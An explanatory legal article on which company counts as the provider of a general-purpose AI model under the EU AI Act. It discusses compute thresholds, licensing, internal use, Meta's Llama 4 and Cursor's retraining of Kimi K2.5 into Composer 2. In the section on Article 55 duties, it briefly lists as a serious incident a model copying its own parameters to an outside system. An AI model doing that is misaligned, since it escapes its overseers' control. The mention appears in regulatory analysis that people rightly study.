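# Who counts as the provider of a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act

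## How the AI Act defines a provider, and what a provider must do

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many kinds of tasks and that companies build into those products. The duties in Chapter V fall on the "provider" of the model.

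Identifying a model's provider can take some work. One company may train a model, another may host the files for download, a third may retrain it on its own data, and a fourth may sell an app that runs on the result. Regulators need to know which of them must keep the documentation, answer questions and pay the fine if something is missing. That depends on the Act's definition of a provider, which is about sixty words long, and on guidelines of 18 July 2025 in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how it reads that definition.

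### The definition, element by element

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions in its online edition of the Act, defines the provider of a general-purpose AI model as the person, company, public authority or other body that develops the model or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies whether the provider charges for the model or gives it away.

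The words "has developed" cover a company that commissions a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an actor B that builds a model on behalf of an actor A. If A places the model on the market, A is the provider. A is also the provider if it develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that C runs. For a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it allows that the consortium itself may be the provider and calls for a case-by-case assessment.

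Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a model on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A company that releases its model at no charge can therefore still be placing it on the market. Because only the first supply counts, a shop or cloud platform that passes on a model already on the EU market does not place it there again. A model can be supplied in several forms, including through an online interface, as a download or in a finished app.

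The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2 exempts models used only for scientific research.

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country. A developer in California that offers its model to customers in Germany has the same core duties as a developer in Paris, and must also appoint a representative in the EU.

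### Providers of models and providers of systems

The Act uses "provider" for two roles that are easy to confuse, the provider of an AI system and the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A model is usually one component of such a system, to which the product maker adds an interface and other software.

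Suppose company X trains a general-purpose model and supplies it in the EU to company Y, which builds a tutoring app on it. X is the provider of the model and has the duties in Chapter V. Y is a downstream provider. It is responsible for the app under the Act's rules on AI systems, but does not normally take on X's duties for the model. If X also builds a chatbot on its model, X is both the model provider and a downstream provider. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the model counts as on the market once X releases that chatbot, even if X never offers the model separately.

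Y's position can change if it retrains the model and the modification is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant modification is whether the retraining took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

### When a model is general-purpose

Article 3(63) describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. In its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that a developer cannot measure its model against this wording. The Commission also thought a list of required capabilities unworkable, so it chose training compute as a proxy, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training.

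The indicator requires that training took more than 10^23 FLOP and that the model can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both size and data. The Commission set the threshold at roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, because recital 98 mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission had proposed a different value in its consultation, but changed it after dropping several smaller models from its reference set. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained those models for research only, and the Commission judged the models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

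A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of internet text meets the indicator and is likely a general-purpose model. A model trained with the same compute only to transcribe speech also meets the indicator, since a transcript is text, but it falls outside the definition if transcription is all it does well. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable. The compute threshold is therefore a first screen, and the legal test is the definition in Article 3(63).

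### When a model has systemic risk

The Act places heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the general-purpose figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact under the criteria in Annex XIII.

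The two compute figures measure different things. For the 10^23 indicator, a developer adds up the compute that directly updated the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, under the guidelines, it counts nearly all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute other models used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute for safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which it distilled the new one. That last exclusion is generous, because a small model can gain much of a very large model's ability without taking on its compute count. The Commission can use its power to designate to reach such a model. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent.

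A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It may use evidence such as benchmark results to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. It may not argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks. The Commission counts the safeguards towards the provider's duty to mitigate those risks.

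### The duties

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream providers, Art. 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
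| Representative in the EU, for providers outside it, Art. 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission, Art. 52 | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity, Art. 55 | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Article 53* describes two sets of documentation. The provider must give the technical file, on request, to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model providers. According to the Commission's published answers to common questions, this file covers the model's architecture, training process and data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must give the second file to downstream providers without being asked. It describes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration and the provenance of its training data, so that the maker of a product can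 understand the model's limits and meet its own obligations.

The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect opt-outs from text and data mining that rights holders make under Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The public summary of training content must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office.

Before placing a model on the market, a provider outside the EU must also give a written mandate to an authorised representative established in the Union. The representative carries out the provider's obligations on its behalf and is the AI Office's contact inside the EU.

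The first extra duty for providers of models with systemic risk is to notify the Commission. Article 52 requires them to do so without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the threshold or they know that it will. Companies allocate computing resources before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute beforehand and to notify it then if the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider reached it. Read literally, Article 3(3) does not make a company the provider of a model until it has placed that model on the market. The Commission addresses this by expecting notice from companies that are training, or planning to train, a model with systemic risk and intend to place it on the market.

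Article 55 then adds four groups of duties:

- The provider evaluates the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.
- It assesses and mitigates systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development and use.
- It tracks serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay.
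- It protects the model and the physical infrastructure around it against theft and misuse.

The term "serious incident" covers deaths, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters to an outside system.

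These duties apply throughout the model's life. The Commission counts that life from the start of the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities, and treats any later work on it by the same provider as part of the same model. A provider that updates its model every few weeks must therefore keep one file current, but does not take on a new set of obligations with each update. Providers may show that they meet Articles 53 and 55 by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means.

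### The open-source exemption

Providers of some openly released models are exempt from the two documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because a model's published parameters reveal little about the data used to train it. The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, however open their licence.

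The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters together with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. Under the Commission's strict reading, the exemption does not apply if any of these four freedoms is missing. A licence for research or non-commercial use only does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a further licence once a product exceeds a set number of monthly users. Such a user cap disqualifies the licence even though it restricts only the largest companies, because the Commission requires that the model be usable without such restrictions.

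Recital 103 denies the open-source exemption to models that their providers offer for money. Under the guidelines, a model is monetised if academics can use it free but businesses must pay, or if it is available only on the provider's own website, with advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts as monetisation, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Providers may sell optional support as long as the model stays free and usable without it.

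The guidelines are less consistent on restrictions that concern safety. One paragraph permits no limits on use except requirements for attribution and for redistribution on comparable terms, but another lets licensors prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory. A developer whose licence prohibits many uses would have to justify each prohibition under the second paragraph.

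### Dates, fines and legal force

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

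Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this later date throughout a model's life, so a provider still refining an older pre-training run keeps the extra time. It does not ask these providers to retrain a model where that is impossible, but they must disclose and justify the gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

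The AI Act was amended just before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was signed on 8 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Omnibus does not change the definitions of provider and placing on the market, Article 2(1)(a), Articles 51 to 55, the maximum fine or the three August dates for model providers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, also shows the definition of provider unchanged. The postponements in the Omnibus apply to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

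Two of its changes affect model providers indirectly. The Commission loses its power to give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act, but still judges whether a code is adequate. The AI Office's exclusive competence to supervise AI systems now extends, with some exceptions, to cases where one company develops the model and another in the same group develops the system.

The guidelines carry less legal weight than the Act. The European Commission acknowledges in them that they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 10^25 threshold is in Article 51 of the Act, but the 10^23 indicator, the one-third criterion and the list of disqualifying licence terms are the Commission's interpretation of the Act's broader wording. A company may act on a different interpretation, but the Commission has said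 it will enforce the Act according to its own, so the company risks a fine and may have to argue its case before the Court.

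## Releasing one's own model: APIs, downloads, other companies' products and the case of Llama 4

A developer that trains a model and sells access to it in the EU under its own name is clearly the provider. Many releases also involve other companies, such as a contractor that trained the model, a platform that hosts its files or a customer that builds it into an app.

The European Commission treats the actor that puts the model on the market as its provider, even if another company trained or hosts it. Suppose a bank pays a laboratory to train a general-purpose model and then releases it under the bank's name. The bank must document a training process that it did not run, so it needs the laboratory's records and would be wise to secure them in the contract. Members of a consortium cannot tell from the guidelines alone whether the coordinator or the consortium itself must answer to the AI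 Office.

### Ways onto the market

The European Commission gives nine examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. In six, the developer supplies the model itself through a software library, an application programming interface (API), a public repository, a physical copy, a cloud service or an installation on the customer's own infrastructure. Two concern a model inside a product, one a chatbot on a website and the other a mobile app in an app store. The last concerns a model that a company uses only in its internal processes.

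The technical form in which a developer supplies a model does not affect whether it has placed the model on the market. With an API, a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The customer never receives the model's parameters, but the developer has still supplied the model for use. The release need not be public, since installing the model on one customer's servers is enough. Only the first supply counts, so a developer that opens an API to EU customers in March and publishes the model's files in June placed the model on the market in March.

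### Internal use

Internal use is the most contestable of the nine examples. The European Commission treats a model that a company uses only internally as placed on the market if the company could not serve its customers without the work the model is used for, or if that work affects people's rights in the Union. This would likely apply to an insurer that trains its own model and uses it to decide claims.

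The Commission adapted this wording from recital 97, which exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption does not imply that every other internal use places a model on the market. Article 3(10) still requires "supply" for distribution or use on the Union market, and a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it in the ordinary sense of the word.

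The question matters in practice because AI laboratories use models they have not released. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release and that Anthropic made substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before deploying it. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 estimate by the evaluator METR that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. If a developer intends to release a model with systemic risk in the EU, its duties already cover the period before release, so the dispute matters most for models that are only ever used inside the company.

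One argument for covering such models relies on a broad reading of "supply". The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, explains commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation extends a similar phrase to goods for use in a trader's own business. On that basis, a developer that gives its own staff access to a model might be supplying it. Pistillo doubts that this fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market". This reading would also make a separate term in the Act, "putting into service", largely redundant, since that term includes supply for a company's own use. Article 2(1)(a) uses "putting into service" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models.

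Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. A laboratory gets little use from a model on its own, so it connects the model to software tools, code and computing resources, creating an AI system. If the laboratory uses that system in the Union, it puts the system into service. Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market, because the provider has built it into its own system. This argument would cover most general-purpose models in serious internal use.

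However, the recital's exemption for internal processes applies "in any case", so it presumably covers these systems too. The outcome would then depend on whether the internal work is essential to something the company offers to others. Writing much of the code for the developer's next commercial model would probably count as essential, while summarising staff meetings probably would not. The guidelines do not explain what makes a process essential.

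A developer could also invoke the exemption in Article 2(6) for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault, but not one that speeds up the development of commercial models. The analogy is reasonable, but it comes from a different law and a court need not adopt it.

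The case for applying the Act is also stronger if staff in a Dublin office use the model than if only staff in San Francisco do, although Pistillo considers it unclear how courts will interpret "on the Union market".

### Models that arrive inside products

A model often reaches Europe as part of another company's product. The European Commission sets out rules for this in paragraphs 56 to 59 of the guidelines, which work as a sequence:

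1. If the developer builds the model into its own product, the model is on the EU market once the developer offers the product or puts it into service there. The developer has the duties for both the model and the system.
2. If the developer first supplies the model to another company on the EU market, the developer is the model's provider. The company that builds the product may be the provider of the resulting system.
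3. If the developer supplies the model outside the EU, and the customer then brings a product containing it into the EU, the model enters the EU market with the product. The developer is normally still the model's provider.
4. If the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", the customer that brings the product into the EU is the provider of the model as well.

If a Korean developer licenses its model to a Canadian company that sells a translation app in Spain, the developer becomes the model's provider when the app goes on sale, even if it has never dealt with a European customer. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the Union to comply with the Act. Without this rule, a model could enter the EU inside a product with no company responsible for the model.

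To avoid this, the Korean developer must exclude both the distribution and the use of its model on the Union market, including its integration into systems intended for that market. The Commission does not prescribe a form, so a term in the licence would presumably be enough. If the developer does so, the Canadian company would need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data for a model it did not train. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model has these duties only for its own changes, but there is no such limit for a company that merely integrates one. If the model poses systemic risk, the Canadian company would also have to evaluate it and mitigate those risks. Without the developer's help, it might be unable to comply and would then have to keep the app out of the EU.

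This part of the guidelines is hard to reconcile with the Act. Under Article 3(3), a provider develops a model or has it developed. A company that licenses a finished model has done neither. If the Commission fined such a company as the model's provider, the company would have a good argument against the fine before the Court of Justice.

### Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 is a family of models that developers can download and build into their own products. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), effective from 5 April 2025, grants a "worldwide" and royalty-free licence to use, modify and distribute the models. It also requires licensees to follow a separate use policy, which contains a restriction relating to the EU.

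Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that incorporate those models are exempt. Meta had used the same clause for Llama 3.3. A user named ptrdvn raised it on the repository Hugging Face in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, and Meta replied that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model was text only. The clause affects Llama 4 Maverick, which accepts images, according to Google Cloud's *Llama 4 Maverick 17B-128E*.

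According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the policy still allows a company based outside the EU to distribute products containing the multimodal models in the EU as part of its normal global business, and to have developers in its EU offices work with the models. A non-EU subsidiary of a European company may also use them if its European affiliates take no part in development or distribution. Meta says the clause "only restricts the rights granted to EU based companies and individuals".

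These terms do not appear to meet the test in paragraph 59, which requires a developer to exclude distribution and use on the Union market, including integration into products intended for that market. Meta clearly withholds the licence from developers based in the EU, but it expressly lets other developers sell products built on the same models to European customers. If an American company sells an app built on Llama 4 Maverick in Germany, Meta is therefore the provider of the model and the American company is the provider of the app. This is an interpretation of the licence and the guidelines, not a ruling by the Commission or a court.

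Meta would have a better argument if a European company ignored the restriction and released its own product. Meta had expressly refused that company a licence, so it would be odd to hold Meta responsible for the breach. Paragraph 59 does not address an exclusion that applies only to some companies. This argument would help Meta little, however, if an American company had already brought the same model into the EU with Meta's permission.

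Meta and its partners seem to limit direct supply in Europe. The OSAI Index (2025), which tracks how open AI models are, recorded in September 2025 that Meta's own Llama API was not available in the EU. Oracle's *Meta Llama 4 Maverick (New)* lists six cloud regions for the model, including São Paulo and London, but none in the EU. Finished products using the model can still reach European customers.

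If Meta is the provider, it is unlikely to qualify for the open-source exemption. Under Meta's licence, a company needs separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. The Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence. It also requires that anyone interested can freely obtain the model, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal to license EU companies.

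Meta's compliance deadline also depends on whether and when Llama 4 reached the EU market. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models placed on that market before 2 August 2025. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, but a release in the United States is not enough. To get the extra time, Meta would need to show that the model had reached the EU before the August 2025 cutoff, for instance inside another company's product. Arguing that it kept Llama 4 out of Europe would weaken that claim. Meta has also refused to sign the Code of Practice, so it would have to demonstrate compliance by other means.

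### Cloud platforms and repositories

Developers often reach product makers through a platform that offers many companies' models. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (Centre on Regulation in Europe), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the Act did not anticipate these platforms and assumes that a developer contracts directly with each customer. They count more than 130 models on Google's platform and more than 1,700 on Microsoft's.

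None of the Act's roles fits a platform well. A "distributor" under the Act passes on AI systems, whereas these platforms mostly pass on models. Meyers and colleagues think it would be wrong to treat a platform as the provider of a model that is already available elsewhere, and a platform that did not develop the model could not fulfil many of a provider's duties. Article 25 places duties on suppliers of components for high-risk systems, but not necessarily on a platform that carries another company's component. Meyers and colleagues suggest that a platform's role should depend on how far it supervises or selects its models, and that it would be strange to regulate a pure repository like a commercial cloud service. They point out that platforms are well placed to pass on warnings about incidents and vulnerabilities. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run model platforms, were among the CERRE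 members that supported the project or gave input, although CERRE attributes the views to the authors alone.

Under the existing rules, a platform does not become the provider by hosting a developer's upload or reselling a model already on the EU market. The guidelines are less helpful when the platform brings the model to Europe. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct-FP8* advertises Meta's model as "Direct from Azure", with Microsoft managing it and selling it under a single licence. Suppose a cloud company obtained a model in the United States on similar terms and was the first to offer it to EU customers, unchanged and outside any product. It would not have developed the model. It also would not have built the model into a system, which is the situation that paragraphs 58 and 59 address. The Commission would probably apply the reasoning of those paragraphs and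 look to the developer first, but none of its examples covers the case.

Few uploaders on Hugging Face, the largest repository of models, mention the Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched its public repositories of models, datasets and demonstration apps for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. The search covered repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine. These contained about 4.2 million descriptive pages (known as cards), more than a million discussions and over 70 million commits (short notes that record changes to files). Two coders independently sorted the 3,332 matches into categories and settled their disagreements. They discarded more than half as irrelevant or not in English, many of them because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language.

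That left 1,394 cards (0.033 per cent of the total), 41 discussions and 132 commits. Of the 1,012 model cards that mention the Act, 955 contain a statement about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two saying that the model complies or that users must ensure compliance themselves. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that these statements tend to assign responsibility without explaining how anyone has met the requirements. Only nine model and dataset cards claim that all or part of the Act does not apply. One owner argued that a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose under the Act, mistaking the Commission's indicator for a legal threshold.

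The discussions show little effective policing by users. Users allege a breach in 15 of the 41, but one user opened ten of those, and others reported that person for spam in three of them. In another discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said they had retired the models partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements.

These figures do not measure how many uploaders break the law. Many of the repositories hold datasets, apps or models too small or specialised to fall under Chapter V, and a provider can publish a training summary without naming the Act. The search also excluded private repositories and those that require users to accept terms before access. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still consider the documentation inadequate. They want Hugging Face to check automatically whether a repository needs documentation and to offer templates for it. Under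 the Commission's reading, an uploader that is the model's provider would still be responsible for completing those templates.

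## Retraining someone else's model: the case of Cursor's Composer 2

A company that builds an unchanged model into an app is normally responsible only for the app. Many companies retrain the model first, for instance on legal documents or their own source code. Under recital 97, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifying company becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission addresses this in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its guidelines.

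### The test of significant change

A downstream modifier is a company that changes someone else's model and is not acting on the original provider's behalf. The Commission treats it as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This follows the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

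Since few companies could apply that test with confidence, the Commission again uses compute as an indicator. A modifier becomes a provider if its retraining used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects retraining on this scale to change a model enough that regulators and product makers need new documentation. It would also usually involve a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright policy and the training summary. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how this much retraining will change that risk.

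The one-third criterion does not apply to the original provider, which never creates a new model by further training its own. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says the final text made this limit explicit.

It can be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's API. The customer uploads examples, but the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights (the model's learned parameters) on its own servers. The European Commission decides such cases individually and names control over the weights as a possible factor. A customer that never holds the weights can argue that the developer made the change, but a company that downloads the weights and retrains them itself cannot.

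### Calculating the compute

For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A company may instead calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using this method, the Commission estimates that an image model trained for 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips used about 10^23 FLOP.

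Suppose a law firm downloads a model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the firm retrains the model on 1 billion tokens of contracts, it uses 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the original compute. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the developer used, to count as a provider. A law firm has far less text than that.

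The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 was much stricter. It set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for modifiers, with a separate test for systemic risk. The law firm would have reached the fixed threshold after training on about 60 billion tokens. With a model ten times larger, 6 billion would have been enough, because each token takes ten times as much compute. The Commission gives this difference as its reason for a relative threshold, which is meant to treat models equally whatever their size without discouraging companies from modifying small ones.

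A modifier may not know the original compute and may have no means of estimating it. The Commission then substitutes a third of the relevant general threshold:

- If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier compares its own compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it uses a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22.

These substitutes can be far stricter than the normal rule. A company retraining a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train may use up to 3 × 10^24 if it knows the original training compute, but only about a ninetieth as much if it does not. Developers must record training compute in the file they keep for the authorities, but modifiers do not receive that file, so a company planning heavy retraining would benefit from asking the developer for the figure.

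### Composer 2 and the one-third criterion

Composer 2 is a coding model that Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools, released in March 2026. Cursor has since renamed its product Grok Build. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of further training. Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large dataset made up mostly of code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and is rewarded for good solutions.

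Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote on X on 20 March 2026 that about a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2 came from the base model, according to the blog of the agency Digital Applied (2026). Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model's, or nine times the Commission's threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's share was 85 per cent for the successor, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi model. That is more than five times the base model's compute.

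Benchmark results mostly suggest that the change was significant. In Cursor's tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Cursor built that benchmark from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 for similar tasks, so a large gain is unsurprising. On the public Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. The evidence from SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, is weaker because Composer 2 scored 73.7, only slightly above the 73.0 that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K2.5.

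Rush argues in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reinforcement learning did more than make Composer more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes. Composer's average score and its best result over repeated attempts both improved during training, which suggests that it was finding new solutions.

Cursor also appears to have controlled the weights. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks ran copies of the model to generate attempts at the tasks, but Cursor ran the training and sent Fireworks the updated weights after each step. Nothing in this arrangement suggests that Cursor was working on Moonshot's behalf. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU under its own name and the model is general-purpose, Cursor is very likely its provider.

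The rules treat an original provider differently from another company that retrains its model. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens, then made K2.5 by training a late checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on another 15 trillion. Under the Commission's broad definition of a model, K2 and K2.5 are probably the same model, unless the second 15 trillion tokens count as a new large pre-training run. If another company had done the same work, it would have used about as much compute as the original training and become the provider of a new model.

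### Whether Composer 2 exceeds 10^25 FLOP

Moonshot's figures also allow a rough estimate of the total training compute. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but as a "mixture-of-experts" model it uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The Commission's formula is meant for dense models, but its general method counts the operations a model performs, so the active parameters are the right ones to use. Moonshot trained on 15 trillion tokens for K2, another 15 trillion for K2.5 and 0.7 trillion in a later stage with longer texts. That gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.7 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

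If this is a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than twice the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But Robinson's figure might refer only to the training that turned K2 into K2.5. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart from Cursor that lists K2 and K2.5 separately, each with 7.5 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute. The equal shares match Moonshot's token counts and suggest that Cursor counts both stages as part of the base. The table includes the narrower reading of Robinson's figure as a lower estimate.

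| Estimate | Moonshot's training (FLOP) | Cursor's training (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, "base" means K2 and K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2, "base" means the K2.5 stage only | 5.9 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, base is 15 per cent | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |

These are estimates from the companies' published figures, not findings by the Commission. They leave out Moonshot's work after pre-training, including its reinforcement learning, for which it published no compute total.

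The guidelines have no specific rule for a company whose modification takes a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Paragraphs 70 and 71 cover a company that becomes the provider by modifying a model already classified as having systemic risk. The modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. On the estimate above, Kimi K2.5 would cross the threshold only if Moonshot's later training and generation of training data added about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

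Article 51(2) nevertheless applies to any general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under paragraph 121 of the guidelines, a company that starts from existing weights must count the compute used to produce them. Cursor would therefore have to add Moonshot's compute to its own. It could object that recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification, so only its own training should count. That objection would help Cursor only under the lower estimate, because under the main estimate its own training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

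### How reliable the estimate is

The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error. Reducing the main estimate by that much leaves 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, and reducing the lower estimate leaves just over 10^25. The total would be below the threshold only if Cursor had used less than 0.7 times as much compute as Moonshot, but Robinson's figure implies that it used three times as much.

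Robinson's "quarter" is a rounded figure from a social media post, and Cursor may not have calculated it in FLOP. Cursor trained partly in low-precision number formats, which let a chip perform more operations per second. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If Cursor measured its share in chip hours or cost, its share in FLOP could be larger than three quarters.

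Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count, because the model generates many attempts at a task before each update. The compute used to generate these attempts seems to count towards the 10^25 threshold, since they are training data that is not public, though the guidelines do not mention them. For the one-third criterion, if the original model has no systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which arguably excludes generating the attempts.

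Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that generating attempts should in theory need a third as many chips as training on them. At that ratio, generating attempts would make up at most a quarter of Cursor's compute. Without it, the main estimate falls to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and Cursor's training still uses more than twice as much compute as the original model's. Whether generating attempts counts is therefore unlikely to change the result of either test.

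### Whether a coding model is general-purpose

Cursor's best argument may be that Composer 2 is too specialised to be a general-purpose model, in which case Chapter V would not apply to it. In the Sequoia interview, Cassano says Cursor cares about "only one task", software engineering inside its own product, and wants to devote all the model's capacity to it.

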